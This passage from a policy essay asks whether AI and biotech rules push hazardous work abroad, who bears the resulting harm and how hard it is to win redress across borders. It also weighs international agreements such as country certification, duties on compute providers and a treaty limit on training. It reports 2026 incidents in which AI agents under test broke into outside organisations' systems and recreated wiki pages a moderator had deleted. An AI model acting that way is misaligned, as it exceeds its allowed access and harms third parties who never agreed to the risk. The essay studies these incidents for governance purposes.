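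In September 1978 Gilbert's team took its materials to Porton Down, a British government site known for its work on biological and chemical weapons, and used a high-containment laboratory there. The experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated the material. After weeks of work, the team found that it had copied the rat insulin gene, which it had already copied at home.

The restrictions on human DNA led one team to cross the Atlantic, but a rival group at the Californian biotechnology company Genentech and the City of Hope hospital changed its method so that it could work in California. It built the human gene from chemicals, and the restrictions didn't apply to a synthetic gene. The group announced its success that same month.

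Gilbert went abroad to use a laboratory that met the American standard, so his trip should not be counted as regulatory arbitrage. American AI developers have similarly sent models to Britain's AI Security Institute for its expertise. If the United States had had more high-containment laboratories, the experiment would have stayed there under the same guidelines. One team's trip is not enough to estimate how often restrictions push work abroad, but it shows why a study of relocation should record the host country's safeguards as well as the move.

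### Research on dangerous pathogens

In October 2014 the American government paused new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to transmit between mammals. Such work is often called gain-of-function research. The government also encouraged researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, later said that the pause had initially halted 21 projects and that his agency had exempted ten of them. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and introduced a review of individual proposals.

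No study seems to have followed the halted projects and counted how many moved abroad. Even perfect records would give an imprecise estimate, because only eleven projects had no exception. If two of the eleven had moved, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 2% to 52%. This research needs high-containment laboratories and trained staff, so a scientist who lost a grant couldn't move to just any country and continue without interruption.

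Discussions of displacement often mention an American grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research organisation, that supported work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The grant began in June 2014, four months before the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, so the pause didn't cause the collaboration. The case shows that a government may already be funding research abroad when it restricts similar work at home. Scientists and officials still disagree about whether the pause should have covered some of the later experiments, and the separate dispute over the origin of COVID-19 is also unresolved.

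President Trump's order of 5 May 2025 told federal agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. It also paused federal funding for such research in the United States until the government had a new policy. A scientist therefore cannot avoid the domestic pause by spending a federal grant in a poorly supervised foreign laboratory. The order has much less effect on work that a foreign government or private donor will fund. There is not yet good evidence whether any project moved because of it.

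### How the cases compare with AI work

Of these cases, only battery recycling and stem-cell research have figures that are much use for estimating how often work moves. The others became well known partly because work moved or people feared that it had, so counting them would exaggerate the rate. They are more useful for showing what makes moving easy.

| Case | Mobility of equipment | Cost of staying within the rule | Access to the home market after moving | Kind of hazard |
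|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery recycling | Plants stay; batteries and lead travel easily | Low on average, probably high for old plants | Open, since lead is easy to ship | Local physical |
| Uber's tests | Cars move in a day | A permit and some delay | Little affected; the tests were not a product | Local physical |
| Stem-cell research | Cells and staff move; laboratories stay | Loss of federal money for new cell lines | Open to published findings | Moral objection; product is knowledge |
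| Insulin gene | Samples move; a special laboratory is needed | High, because suitable laboratories were scarce | Open to published findings | Feared spread of altered bacteria |
| Pathogen research | Samples move; a special laboratory is needed | Loss of federal money | Open to published findings | Physical and able to spread; also informational |

Frontier training has most in common with battery recycling. In both, the plant is expensive and fixed, while the inputs and the product are easier to move, at least if the AI developer can use chips that are already abroad. Johnson Controls' earlier plant in Mexico suggests that foreign capacity built for ordinary commercial reasons can later make it easier to respond to a strict rule. A developer with a large data centre in Malaysia would be in a similar position. However, the United States had an agreement with Mexico that allowed the battery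 trade, but it restricts exports of advanced chips. A frontier developer might also lose access to its home market, which wasn't a risk under the lead limit.

Small training jobs are closer to stem-cell research, because a team that fine-tunes or distils a model may also be able to find another funder or a foreign partner. Judging by the stem-cell figures, a restriction could slow such work considerably at first but lose much of its effect within a few years as well-connected teams adapt. AI teams would probably adapt faster, because a model is a file and is easier to move than a living cell line.

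Testing a model through an interface is even easier to move than Uber's fleet, and like Uber's tests, it may not yield a product that the home government could keep out. Arizona's officials knew within hours that a car had killed someone and stopped the tests within days, but if a foreign contractor leaked a method for removing a model's safeguards, the host government might never find out. A virology trial is more like the insulin and pathogen research because it needs a suitable laboratory.

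In each of these cases, at least some people had a lawful way to continue at home. Recyclers could install filters, Uber could apply for a permit, stem-cell researchers could use private money, Genentech could synthesise a gene, and ten of the 21 pathogen projects got exceptions. The cases are therefore much better evidence about the effects of conditions than about the effects of bans. In the last section's example of an informational hazard, conditions that reduced the harm at home from 100 to 60 would lower the home state's expected harm from 20 to 15.6, even if 20% of the projects left, which is about the share in the higher estimate for battery recycling. A ban on a whole class of training runs would give developers no such option, so more of them might leave.

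## Who bears the harm when the work is done elsewhere

The families near Mexico's battery recyclers had no say in the American rule that brought more lead to their area. Hazardous AI work done abroad could also harm people who never agreed to it, including some who live far from where it is done.

| Group | Harm most likely to reach them | Consent | Gain | Whom they could sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
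| Host residents | Pollution, accidents, an escaped pathogen | Only through their government | Jobs, taxes and fees | The operator, usually in a local court |
| Workers | Injury, infection, psychological harm | By contract, if the employer described the job honestly | Wages | Their employer, and perhaps the developer that hired it |
| Outside organisations | Break-ins, lost data, repair costs | None | Little or nothing | The developer or evaluator, often in another country |
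| Home population | Leaked weights or findings, attacks from abroad | Indirect, if their government's rule caused the move | Less local hazard, and perhaps use of the model | The developer, if it still has a presence at home |
| Everyone else | Leaked weights or findings, attacks from abroad | None | Perhaps safer or more useful models | Probably nobody they could identify |

Residents and workers in the host country can see the facility, and they usually know whom to blame if it harms them. An organisation on another continent may not know that it has been harmed.

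### Tests that reached outside organisations

Several times in 2026, AI agents under test broke into outsiders' computers. These were containment failures. The developers had not moved the tests to escape a rule, but the incidents show that a test can harm people far from the test site.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI was both developer and evaluator, so every company involved was American. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its tests were responsible. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, OpenAI recognised its role only after Hugging Face had gone public and reported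 the attack to law enforcement.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for a complete record of the agents' activity and $100m worth of computing power for developers and researchers to build better defences. The computing power would not have compensated Hugging Face directly. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request. Delangue ruled out a lawsuit because, according to the Russian news report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), his company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish to spend years in court against the largest AI developers.

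Others did sue OpenAI, including Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that filed a case in San Francisco on 29 September. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports LASST's claim that it was harmed by having to divert resources to explaining the incident to regulators and the public. LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Florida's attorney general also sued, and National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) reports that he wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. As reported, neither suit seeks money for Hugging Face.

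An Australian government agency waited much longer to learn it had been breached. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents that a minister released to parliament in November. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It sent the email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office heard nine days after that.

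OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. The agency still had to investigate the breach and take the portal offline. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email. He also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites, which would make potential victims pay for part of their own protection.

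The government set up a task force and is considering whether the breach violated Australian law and whether to make reporting compulsory. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about a later incident within 48 hours. Australia has so far received an apology and faster warnings, but no compensation has been reported.

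Anthropic found similar incidents when it checked its records after OpenAI's announcement. Its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests that involved Irregular, the outside evaluator. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs, so roughly one run in 47,000 caused a breach. A developer that runs enough tests can therefore expect some accidents even if each test is very unlikely to cause one.

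The first of the three breaches happened in April, and Anthropic identified them on 24 July. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations, but reached only two. None of the organisations had noticed the activity at the time, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*. Anthropic did not name them, so outsiders can't tell which countries they are in or whether they received any money. Not For Private Gain says Meta's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and the report that IT Pro linked to attributes that incident to misconfigurations at Irregular as well.

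Some victims have very little bargaining power. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI agents made unwanted edits to a small wiki in June, and that when a moderator deleted their pages, backup copies appeared. OpenAI later said it had historically treated such misbehaviour as a research question to write up in its publications, which may help explain why it was slow to warn outsiders.

By the October hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day on computing to search its records for more incidents. This large expense helps find victims but does not compensate them.

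### Workers in Nairobi

Some AI work harms the people who do it. Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with a large office in Nairobi, hired Kenyans to read and label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, which used the labels to help keep such material out of ChatGPT. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that the workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Later that year, some of them asked Kenya's parliament to investigate. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes them as part of a wider campaign by people who moderated content for ChatGPT, Facebook and TikTok to make the companies answer for the psychological harm.

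The labels made ChatGPT safer for users worldwide, while the workers in Nairobi bore most of the distress. Low wages probably drew the work to Kenya, as with other data labelling, but the case still shows what can happen when a developer pays a foreign contractor to do harmful work.

The main lawsuits are against Meta and its contractors, over Facebook moderation. They won't decide what OpenAI owes its labellers, but a ruling that a company is responsible for a contractor's workers would help anyone who later sued OpenAI. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, brought the first case in 2022, and a group of nearly 200 brought another in 2023. They accuse the companies of forced labour, unfair dismissal and causing mental harm. AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) reports that the moderators are seeking $1.6bn, about $8m each. Sama says it offered four times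 the local minimum wage and unlimited mental health support.

The case has moved slowly. Justice Nduma Nderi postponed a ruling in February 2026, and the court later ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination. The parties were back in court on 19 October, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026). One petitioner, quoted in allAfrica's *Kenya*, said that the group was receiving no mental health care and that most members were getting worse. A further 30 former moderators are claiming 3.6bn Kenyan shillings, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

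### Gas turbines across the state line

Residents of Southaven, Mississippi, live near a power plant that serves a data centre in another state. xAI, the Elon Musk company behind the chatbot Grok, runs the data centre, Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* places the plant about a mile from it, in Mississippi.

Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the gas turbines would not need an air permit because it regarded them as mobile and temporary, since each would stay on a trailer. xAI then installed at least 27 of them between August and December, according to a lawsuit that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, filed in April 2026. The order of events would fit regulatory arbitrage, but the site also had the practical advantage of being close to the data centre. xAI had used turbines at its first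 Memphis site too, where the NAACP said as many as 35 ran without permits. xAI later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15.

The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) summarises the NAACP's complaint, which estimates that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year. Nitrogen oxides contribute to smog, and formaldehyde can cause cancer. The court has not tested these estimates. The NAACP's more recent figure for nitrogen oxides is over 5,000 tons, presumably because xAI has added turbines.

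The federal government sided with xAI and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that federal agencies rely on AI and that Mississippi had decided no permit was necessary. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October 2026. On 30 October she also rejected xAI's request for dismissal and held that the turbines were not mobile sources. The case could still go either way. *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026) reports that on 30 November the government asked for permission to appeal. If a higher court lets the government end such lawsuits, residents will lose a way to challenge pollution that both the state and federal governments have accepted.

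The state regulator responded that the ruling doesn't bind it because it isn't a party to the case, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*, which puts the number of temporary turbines at 69. xAI has said it will remove them by July 2027, and has a permit for 41 permanent ones. TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026) adds that penalties could reach about €107,000 a day for each violation. In a lawsuit of this kind, though, the money goes mainly to the US Treasury. A resident whose asthma got worse would need to bring a separate claim and show that the exhaust was responsible.

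Mississippi has enforced some of its rules against xAI. It found that the company had started building in Southaven without water permits, and xAI told investors that the fines could reach $6.1m. That is about 0.03% of the $20bn it plans to invest there.

### Following one claim across borders

Suppose an American developer hires a Malaysian contractor to test an agent. The agent escapes and shuts down a Spanish hospital's computers, and a patient suffers a permanent injury because her treatment comes too late.

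She first has to find out who was responsible. The hospital may know only that somebody attacked it from rented servers, and the Medicare case shows that a victim may know even less. The developer and the contractor may blame each other if she traces the agent. Courts in many countries don't automatically make a company pay for an independent contractor's negligence, but they may if the company controlled the work or chose the contractor carelessly. Meta relies on a similar distinction in Kenya, where it argues that Sama handled the moderators' employment.

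Next she has to choose a court. Spain's courts would probably hear the case because the injury happened there. She might prefer California if the developer's money is there, but American judges can decline a case that a foreign court could hear more conveniently. In 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary killed thousands of people in Bhopal. A federal judge in New York sent the victims' claims to India, even though the parent company was American. Union Carbide settled there in 1989 for $470m.

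A developer can also argue that the victim's local court has no power over it. Meta did this in Kenya, and the Court of Appeal rejected the argument only in September 2024, about two years after Motaung sued. Two Ethiopians are also suing Meta in Kenya, alleging that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred during the war in Tigray. One is the son of a professor murdered in November 2021 after posts about him spread on the site. *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that the case was due back in court on 12 November 2026, five years after the professor's death.

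The patient then has to prove that the agent caused her injury. The agent's activity log would be the best evidence, but the developer probably has it. Clubic's *Première cyberattaque menée par un agent autonome* compares the Hugging Face records to an aircraft's black box that stays in the manufacturer's safe. A US law does let federal judges order American companies to hand over evidence for a foreign lawsuit. Even if she gets the log, the developer could argue that the hospital's poor security was partly to blame.

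Proving the cause of an informational harm would be harder still. Suppose three laboratories discover the same dangerous method, and years later a criminal uses it. If each is equally likely to have leaked it, the probability for any one is only a third, so a victim who must show that a particular laboratory was more likely than not the source would lose against all three. In 1980, California's Supreme Court relaxed this requirement for makers of an identical drug and let a victim claim damages from them in proportion to their market shares. Courts couldn't divide liability this way among laboratories that keep a method secret, because those laboratories have no market shares.

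Finally, the patient has to collect the money. If the developer has no assets in Spain or elsewhere in the EU, she can ask a court in California to enforce the Spanish judgment. California courts generally enforce foreign judgments, other than fines, if the foreign court had jurisdiction and followed fair procedures. A defendant with enough money can contest enforcement for years. Ecuadorean villagers won a judgment of about $9.5bn against Chevron over oil pollution, but in 2014 an American judge blocked its enforcement in the United States after finding that their lawyer had obtained it by fraud.

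If the patient has a 60% chance of getting past each of the four stages, her chance of getting past all of them is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. A $5m claim would then be worth about $650,000 before legal fees, and she might reasonably decide not to sue. If the injury had happened near the developer's head office, proving the cause might be the only serious obstacle, and the claim would be worth $3m. Moving a local hazard abroad would then save the developer about $2.35m in expected liability for each such injury. Moving the test of an agent that attacks over the internet would save much less, because the victim may be in a foreign country wherever the test takes place.

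### Who pays under the contract, and when a government is immune

A developer and an outside evaluator can agree in advance which of them will pay for an accident. One may promise to cover the other's losses (an indemnity), or they may cap what either can claim from the other. The cap does not bind a victim, because she has not signed the contract, but the contract can still affect how much she receives.

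Suppose an accident causes a loss of $20m. The evaluator has assets of $3m, and the contract caps its liability to the developer at $1m. If the victim wins against the developer, the developer pays her $20m and recovers $1m from the evaluator. If she can win only against the evaluator, she gets at most $3m and bears the other $17m. An indemnity from the developer or an insurance policy for the full $20m could cover the rest. A developer that wanted to limit its own liability would therefore choose a small contractor, offer it no indemnity and take as little part in the test as possible.

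After the breaches involving Irregular, Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. With that statement, Anthropic committed to preventing a repeat but did not promise to pay the three organisations.

A victim may have no claim if a government body ran the test. Countries are generally immune from lawsuits in one another's courts, with exceptions that rarely fit a remote accident. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a man's claim that Ethiopia had infected his computer in Maryland with spyware. US law allows some claims against foreign states for injuries in the United States, but the court held that the whole wrong had to take place there, and Ethiopia had acted partly from abroad. By the same reasoning, if an AI agent from Britain's AI Security Institute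 accidentally attacked an American company, the company would probably have to sue in Britain, where the law lets people sue the government for many civil wrongs.

A foreign victim of an American government test would be worse off. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but it excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that this exclusion covers any injury suffered abroad, even if officials made the negligent decision in the United States. A Spanish hospital harmed by an accident at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation therefore could not sue under the Act, and would have to hope for a voluntary payment or help from its own government.

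Private firms that work for foreign governments have less protection from lawsuits than the governments themselves. When WhatsApp sued NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, in California, NSO claimed immunity because its customers were foreign states. An appeals court rejected the claim in 2021. If a public institute hires a contractor, a victim may therefore be able to sue the contractor, though the contractor may not be able to pay.

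### Whether a host can accept the risk

Host governments can have good reasons to accept hazardous work, since it may bring wages and taxes that a poor country badly needs. Outsiders who object are deciding for people who would lose that income. When Meta ended a major contract with Sama in April 2026, 1,108 people in Nairobi were due to lose their jobs. PressAfrik's *IA au Kenya* describes how some workers were angry at colleagues who had told journalists about intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses, because they blamed them for the loss of the contract. Those workers evidently preferred to have the jobs, despite the conditions.

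This argument is convincing when the people who face the risk understand it and can refuse. The Kenyan lawsuits raise doubts about both conditions. One issue in the lawsuits is whether recruiters told moderators enough about the job, and someone who has moved to Nairobi for work may not be able to afford to quit. Fairwork, a project that rates working conditions, gave Sama three points out of ten.

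A government may also consent to work that its residents oppose. Mississippi exempted xAI's turbines, yet families living nearby support a lawsuit over the exhaust. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs so much that it has effectively sided with Meta against the people suing the company. That is one writer's opinion, but the conflict of interest is real, because a government that earns money from the work will find it harder to protect the people the work harms.

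A government can accept risks only on behalf of its own people, even if it is well informed and they all agree. Malaysia could accept the risk of a laboratory accident in Malaysia, but not the risk that a test there would disrupt a hospital in Spain. International law has long recognised a similar principle. In the 1930s the United States brought a claim against Canada because fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, had damaged farms in Washington State. The arbitrators held in 1941 that no state may let people use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. It is less clear how the principle applies to harm from leaked information or an AI agent, and only a state could bring such a claim.

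The objection is strongest for informational hazards, because a small host bears so little of the harm that its consent is almost no evidence that the work is worthwhile. But the objection also applies to work done at home. The United States didn't ask Australia's permission before OpenAI tested the agent that entered the Medicare portal. If hazardous tests needed the consent of everyone they might affect, no country could run them, even the tests that make everyone safer. The objection therefore counts against relocation in particular only if the move makes an accident more likely or redress for victims less likely.

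The home population is in a more awkward position if its government's ban has pushed a local hazard abroad. If the ban predictably sends the work to a place with weaker safeguards, the home government shares some responsibility for the result, as the United States arguably did for the lead that reached Mexican families. Voters may still reasonably say that the developer and the host chose to do the work there.

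Before allowing a test, a host country can require the developer to carry insurance, keep logs that victims can obtain, and agree to answer lawsuits in the country where the harm occurs. These conditions can do more for people in other countries than a consent form would. But a developer that came for the lighter rules might then go elsewhere, and the host would lose the income.

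## Agreements that reduce the gain from moving

A host country that sets conditions can lose the work to one that doesn't, so governments have a reason to set conditions together. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argues that international bodies may have to monitor compliance where states have incentives to undercut one another's rules. In the relocation inequality, an agreement can reduce what a developer saves by moving (compliance costs, delay and liability) or increase what moving costs it (relocation expenses, lost markets and penalties).

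If every possible host country enforced the home country's rules equally well, developers would save nothing by moving. No agreement is likely to achieve this. The available agreements differ in which cost they change, whether they cover work that never becomes a product, and which countries have to join.

| Measure | What changes for the developer | Work never sold | States that must take part |
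|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying countries and restricting trade with the rest | Greater risk of losing markets; chips harder to get | Reached only through chips or through goods made with the model | A group with large markets, plus the chip suppliers |
| Duties on companies that rent out computers | Moving costs more; a better chance of getting caught | Large training runs covered; most tests missed | Main hosts and the providers' home countries |
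| Treaty limit on training | Few places left to go; severe penalties | Training covered; most tests missed | The United States and China, then nearly everyone |
| Mutual recognition of tests | Less cost and delay in complying | Little effect, since unsold work needs few approvals | Each country whose approval the developer needs |
| Licences for hazardous tests | Less delay and legal uncertainty at home | Covered | The home state alone |

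### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose rules and enforcement meet a common minimum. National regulators would license and inspect developers. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting chips to those countries.

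Aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration can then ban a country's airlines from operating in the United States if the country's oversight falls short, and China and the EU have related policies. An airline that wants to fly to those markets therefore gains little from a lax regulator at home.

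Trager and colleagues' scheme leaves inspections to national regulators, which should make it easier for leading AI countries to accept. A country with a frontier developer wouldn't have to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories. Trager and colleagues mention a belief that some states used International Atomic Energy Agency inspections to discover others' technological secrets.

Suppose Canada is certified and Malaysia is not, and a Canadian developer could save $1.8bn by training a model in Malaysia. (These figures are illustrative, like those in earlier examples.) If it can rent everything it needs there, the move costs $0.2bn and leaves a gain of $1.6bn. Certified countries would otherwise buy $20bn of its services. The move stops paying once the chance that the import ban catches the model passes

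*1.6 ÷ 20 = 8%*

If a ban on chip exports also forced the developer to use older chips, at an extra cost of $1bn, a 3% chance would be enough.

Suppose that each year Malaysia earns $50m from hosting and exports $2bn of goods that contain AI or were designed with it. If certified states refused 5% of those exports, it would lose $100m. Malaysia would then be better off seeking certification, even if it lost all the hosting work, as long as the required regulator cost less than $50m a year. A country with the same hosting income but a tenth of the exports would lose only $10m, so it would do better to stay out. Small countries with little to export are again the most likely hosts.

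The import ban covers more than the EU's AI Act because it applies to goods made with AI as well as AI itself. In principle, it would cover a drug that a company designed with a model it never sold, but nothing about the drug shows which model designed it. Where certified and uncertified goods look alike, some industries trace them through the whole supply chain, as the Forest Stewardship Council does with timber. Tracing an idea that came from a model is much harder than tracing a digital file that somebody has marked.

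A developer could also send its product through a certified country that didn't enforce the ban. Trager and colleagues would address this by making enforcement a condition of certification, so that every member must write the trade restrictions into its own law. States would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the agreement, whereas enforcement is usually what requires joint action.

The scheme does little to stop dangerous-capability tests from moving abroad. A foreign evaluator needs only a login and sells only a report, so neither the chip ban nor the import ban would affect it much. The common standard could also require regulators to stop developers from sending models to testers in uncertified countries. This rule would be worth adding because the developer usually has far more to lose at home than the tester does.

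In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the scheme and that the trade restrictions would push others to join. They cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and others that gives some support for relying on trade. It found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but that those with a trade component were much more likely to succeed.

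Certification is a plausible remedy for small permissive hosts but a poor one for the largest, so its founders would probably have to include the United States. The United States has most of the world's advanced computing, and a European ban on goods containing uncertified American AI would cut European companies off from much of the AI they use.

A common minimum standard that many governments can accept may be very low. Countries could add stricter rules, as many do in aviation, but a developer could still avoid those by moving. If the home rule costs $400m to obey and the common minimum costs $100m, moving still saves $300m, so the agreement would remove only a quarter of the saving. It might, however, exclude the most dangerous host countries.

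Poorer countries have a different complaint, which is that a ban on chip exports could keep them from getting data centres. Most had no public cloud region in 2023. Trager and colleagues propose that the organisation monitor companies on behalf of states that can't afford a regulator, which would make joining cheaper. They also propose that an international body help spread the technology's benefits. These proposals seem a good answer for a country that wants data centres and would accept safety rules. They don't help a country that attracts companies only because it has no rules, but the scheme is meant to remove that attraction.

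### Records kept by computing providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes requiring companies that rent out computing power to keep records of large customers, check who those customers are, verify some of what they do, and cut off those who break the rules. Banks already have similar duties under anti-money-laundering rules.

Compute providers collect much of the information needed to identify large training runs, because they use it for billing. The number of chips, their speed and the length of the rental give an upper limit on how many operations a customer has run. Power use and traffic between machines help distinguish a large training run from ordinary use of a finished model.

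A developer might try to hide a training run by splitting it among providers. If the reporting threshold were 10²⁶ operations and four providers each handled a quarter of the run, each would see only 2.5 × 10²⁵. The paper therefore recommends watching the rate of use as well as the total. Each provider would then notice a customer renting enough chips to pass the threshold if it kept renting them.

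None of this shows whether the developer filtered dangerous material out of its data or ran a required safety test. Today the provider could find out only by reading the customer's code and data, which customers won't allow. Some chips have a protected area that could confirm a single fact about a job and keep the rest secret, but nobody had fully validated the technique for this purpose when the paper appeared in 2024.

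Provider duties make moving harder, because fewer data centres will accept a customer with something to hide, and they make a penalty more likely. Their clear advantage over an import ban is that they apply even if the developer never sells the model. However, the paper limits them to frontier-scale customers, partly to protect everyone else's privacy, so most tests and small rounds of post-training would go unrecorded. A developer that owns its data centres would keep records on itself, and the paper acknowledges that such companies need more outside scrutiny.

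The paper also warns that if one country imposes these duties alone, providers and customers may move to countries with lighter ones, and the riskiest projects may be among those that go. It recommends an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering, and suggests that chip-producing countries could supply chips only to countries that take part. American companies operate about half of foreign data-centre projects by value, so the United States could cover a large share of them through its own companies, although their customers could still switch to a local or Chinese provider.

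Allies may object to American companies reporting on their citizens. Europe's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. As a compromise, the paper suggests that providers report to the customer's own government, which would then share some of the information with Washington.

The paper built on an order by President Biden that would have required providers to identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The remote-access rule of November 2026 brought back customer checks, but these establish whether a customer is Chinese, so a reckless American developer would pass them.

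### A treaty limit on training

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further, with a draft treaty that would halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes such AI would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods.

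The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about three times as many operations as the treaty would allow. Developers could carry out runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations only after submitting their code and data and getting written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval. For post-training, including any further training of existing models, the ban would start at 10²³ operations.

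Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, open to inspection. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, ten weeks to reach 10²³ and two years to reach 10²⁴. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, those times become 18 days, six months and five years. A small undeclared cluster would be nearly useless for pre-training, but it could exceed the post-training limit within a year. Distilling a model with 1,000 examples would use far less computation than any of the limits allow.

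Verification starts with finding the chips. Members would have 120 days to register their clusters and move them into declared sites. Scher and colleagues think data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find ones with around 10,000. To find smaller ones, inspectors would depend on local authorities to search sales records, question technicians and investigate smuggling.

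That dependence is a serious weakness. A hidden data centre with 5,000 H100s, running at 40% of full speed, would pass 10²⁴ operations in about six days. The host government would be best placed to find it but might not want to. Scher and colleagues propose adding whistleblower schemes and short-notice inspections, but these would work best in countries that had joined willingly.

Countries outside the treaty would get no AI chips or chip-making equipment from its members. If one of them pursued superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and eventually take stronger measures to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Moving would therefore be very expensive for a developer and expose it to penalties no company could absorb, whether or not it planned to sell anything.

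The United States and China would both have to join an agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the limit elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. They acknowledge that neither government was willing to agree to a halt in 2025.

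Better training methods would also weaken the limit. The computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year, so a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train now might need only 10²⁴ in a little over two years. The treaty would therefore restrict research on training methods too. This creates a new relocation problem, because a researcher can move abroad without taking any chips. Scher and colleagues think perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and propose to monitor them through interviews and intelligence work. This would intrude heavily on scientists who may have done nothing wrong, and the paper itself calls research restrictions "normally a bad idea".

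A training limit would also tend to preserve the existing ranking of companies. People could keep using models trained before the treaty, but a newcomer couldn't train one as large. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Mistral, a French AI developer, and others argued in September 2026 that a coordinated slowdown would favour the leading firms. Mistral has an interest in saying so, but the objection is largely right for a limit of this kind. Members could make the leaders license their models to rivals on fair terms, though that would also spread any dangers the models pose.

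The objection is weaker against ordinary safety duties, because governments can make small companies do less, as California does.

Poorer countries would have little say in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. At first, only the United States and China would sit on its governing council, and each could veto changes. The treaty would offer other members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. In return, they would give up independent control of their larger computing clusters and accept limits set by the two countries with the most powerful AI companies.

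The treaty would hardly affect where evaluators test existing models, because asking a model questions isn't training and removing its safeguards often takes little computing power. The treaty's technical body could also exempt safety evaluations that needed a larger run.

### Making it easier to test at home

A developer also has less reason to leave if complying with the rule takes less time and money. Suppose it wants to release a model in three countries, and each requires its own test lasting 20 working days. The tests take 60 working days if they are done one after another. If all three governments accept the first result, the developer saves 40 working days and the model still goes through a full test.

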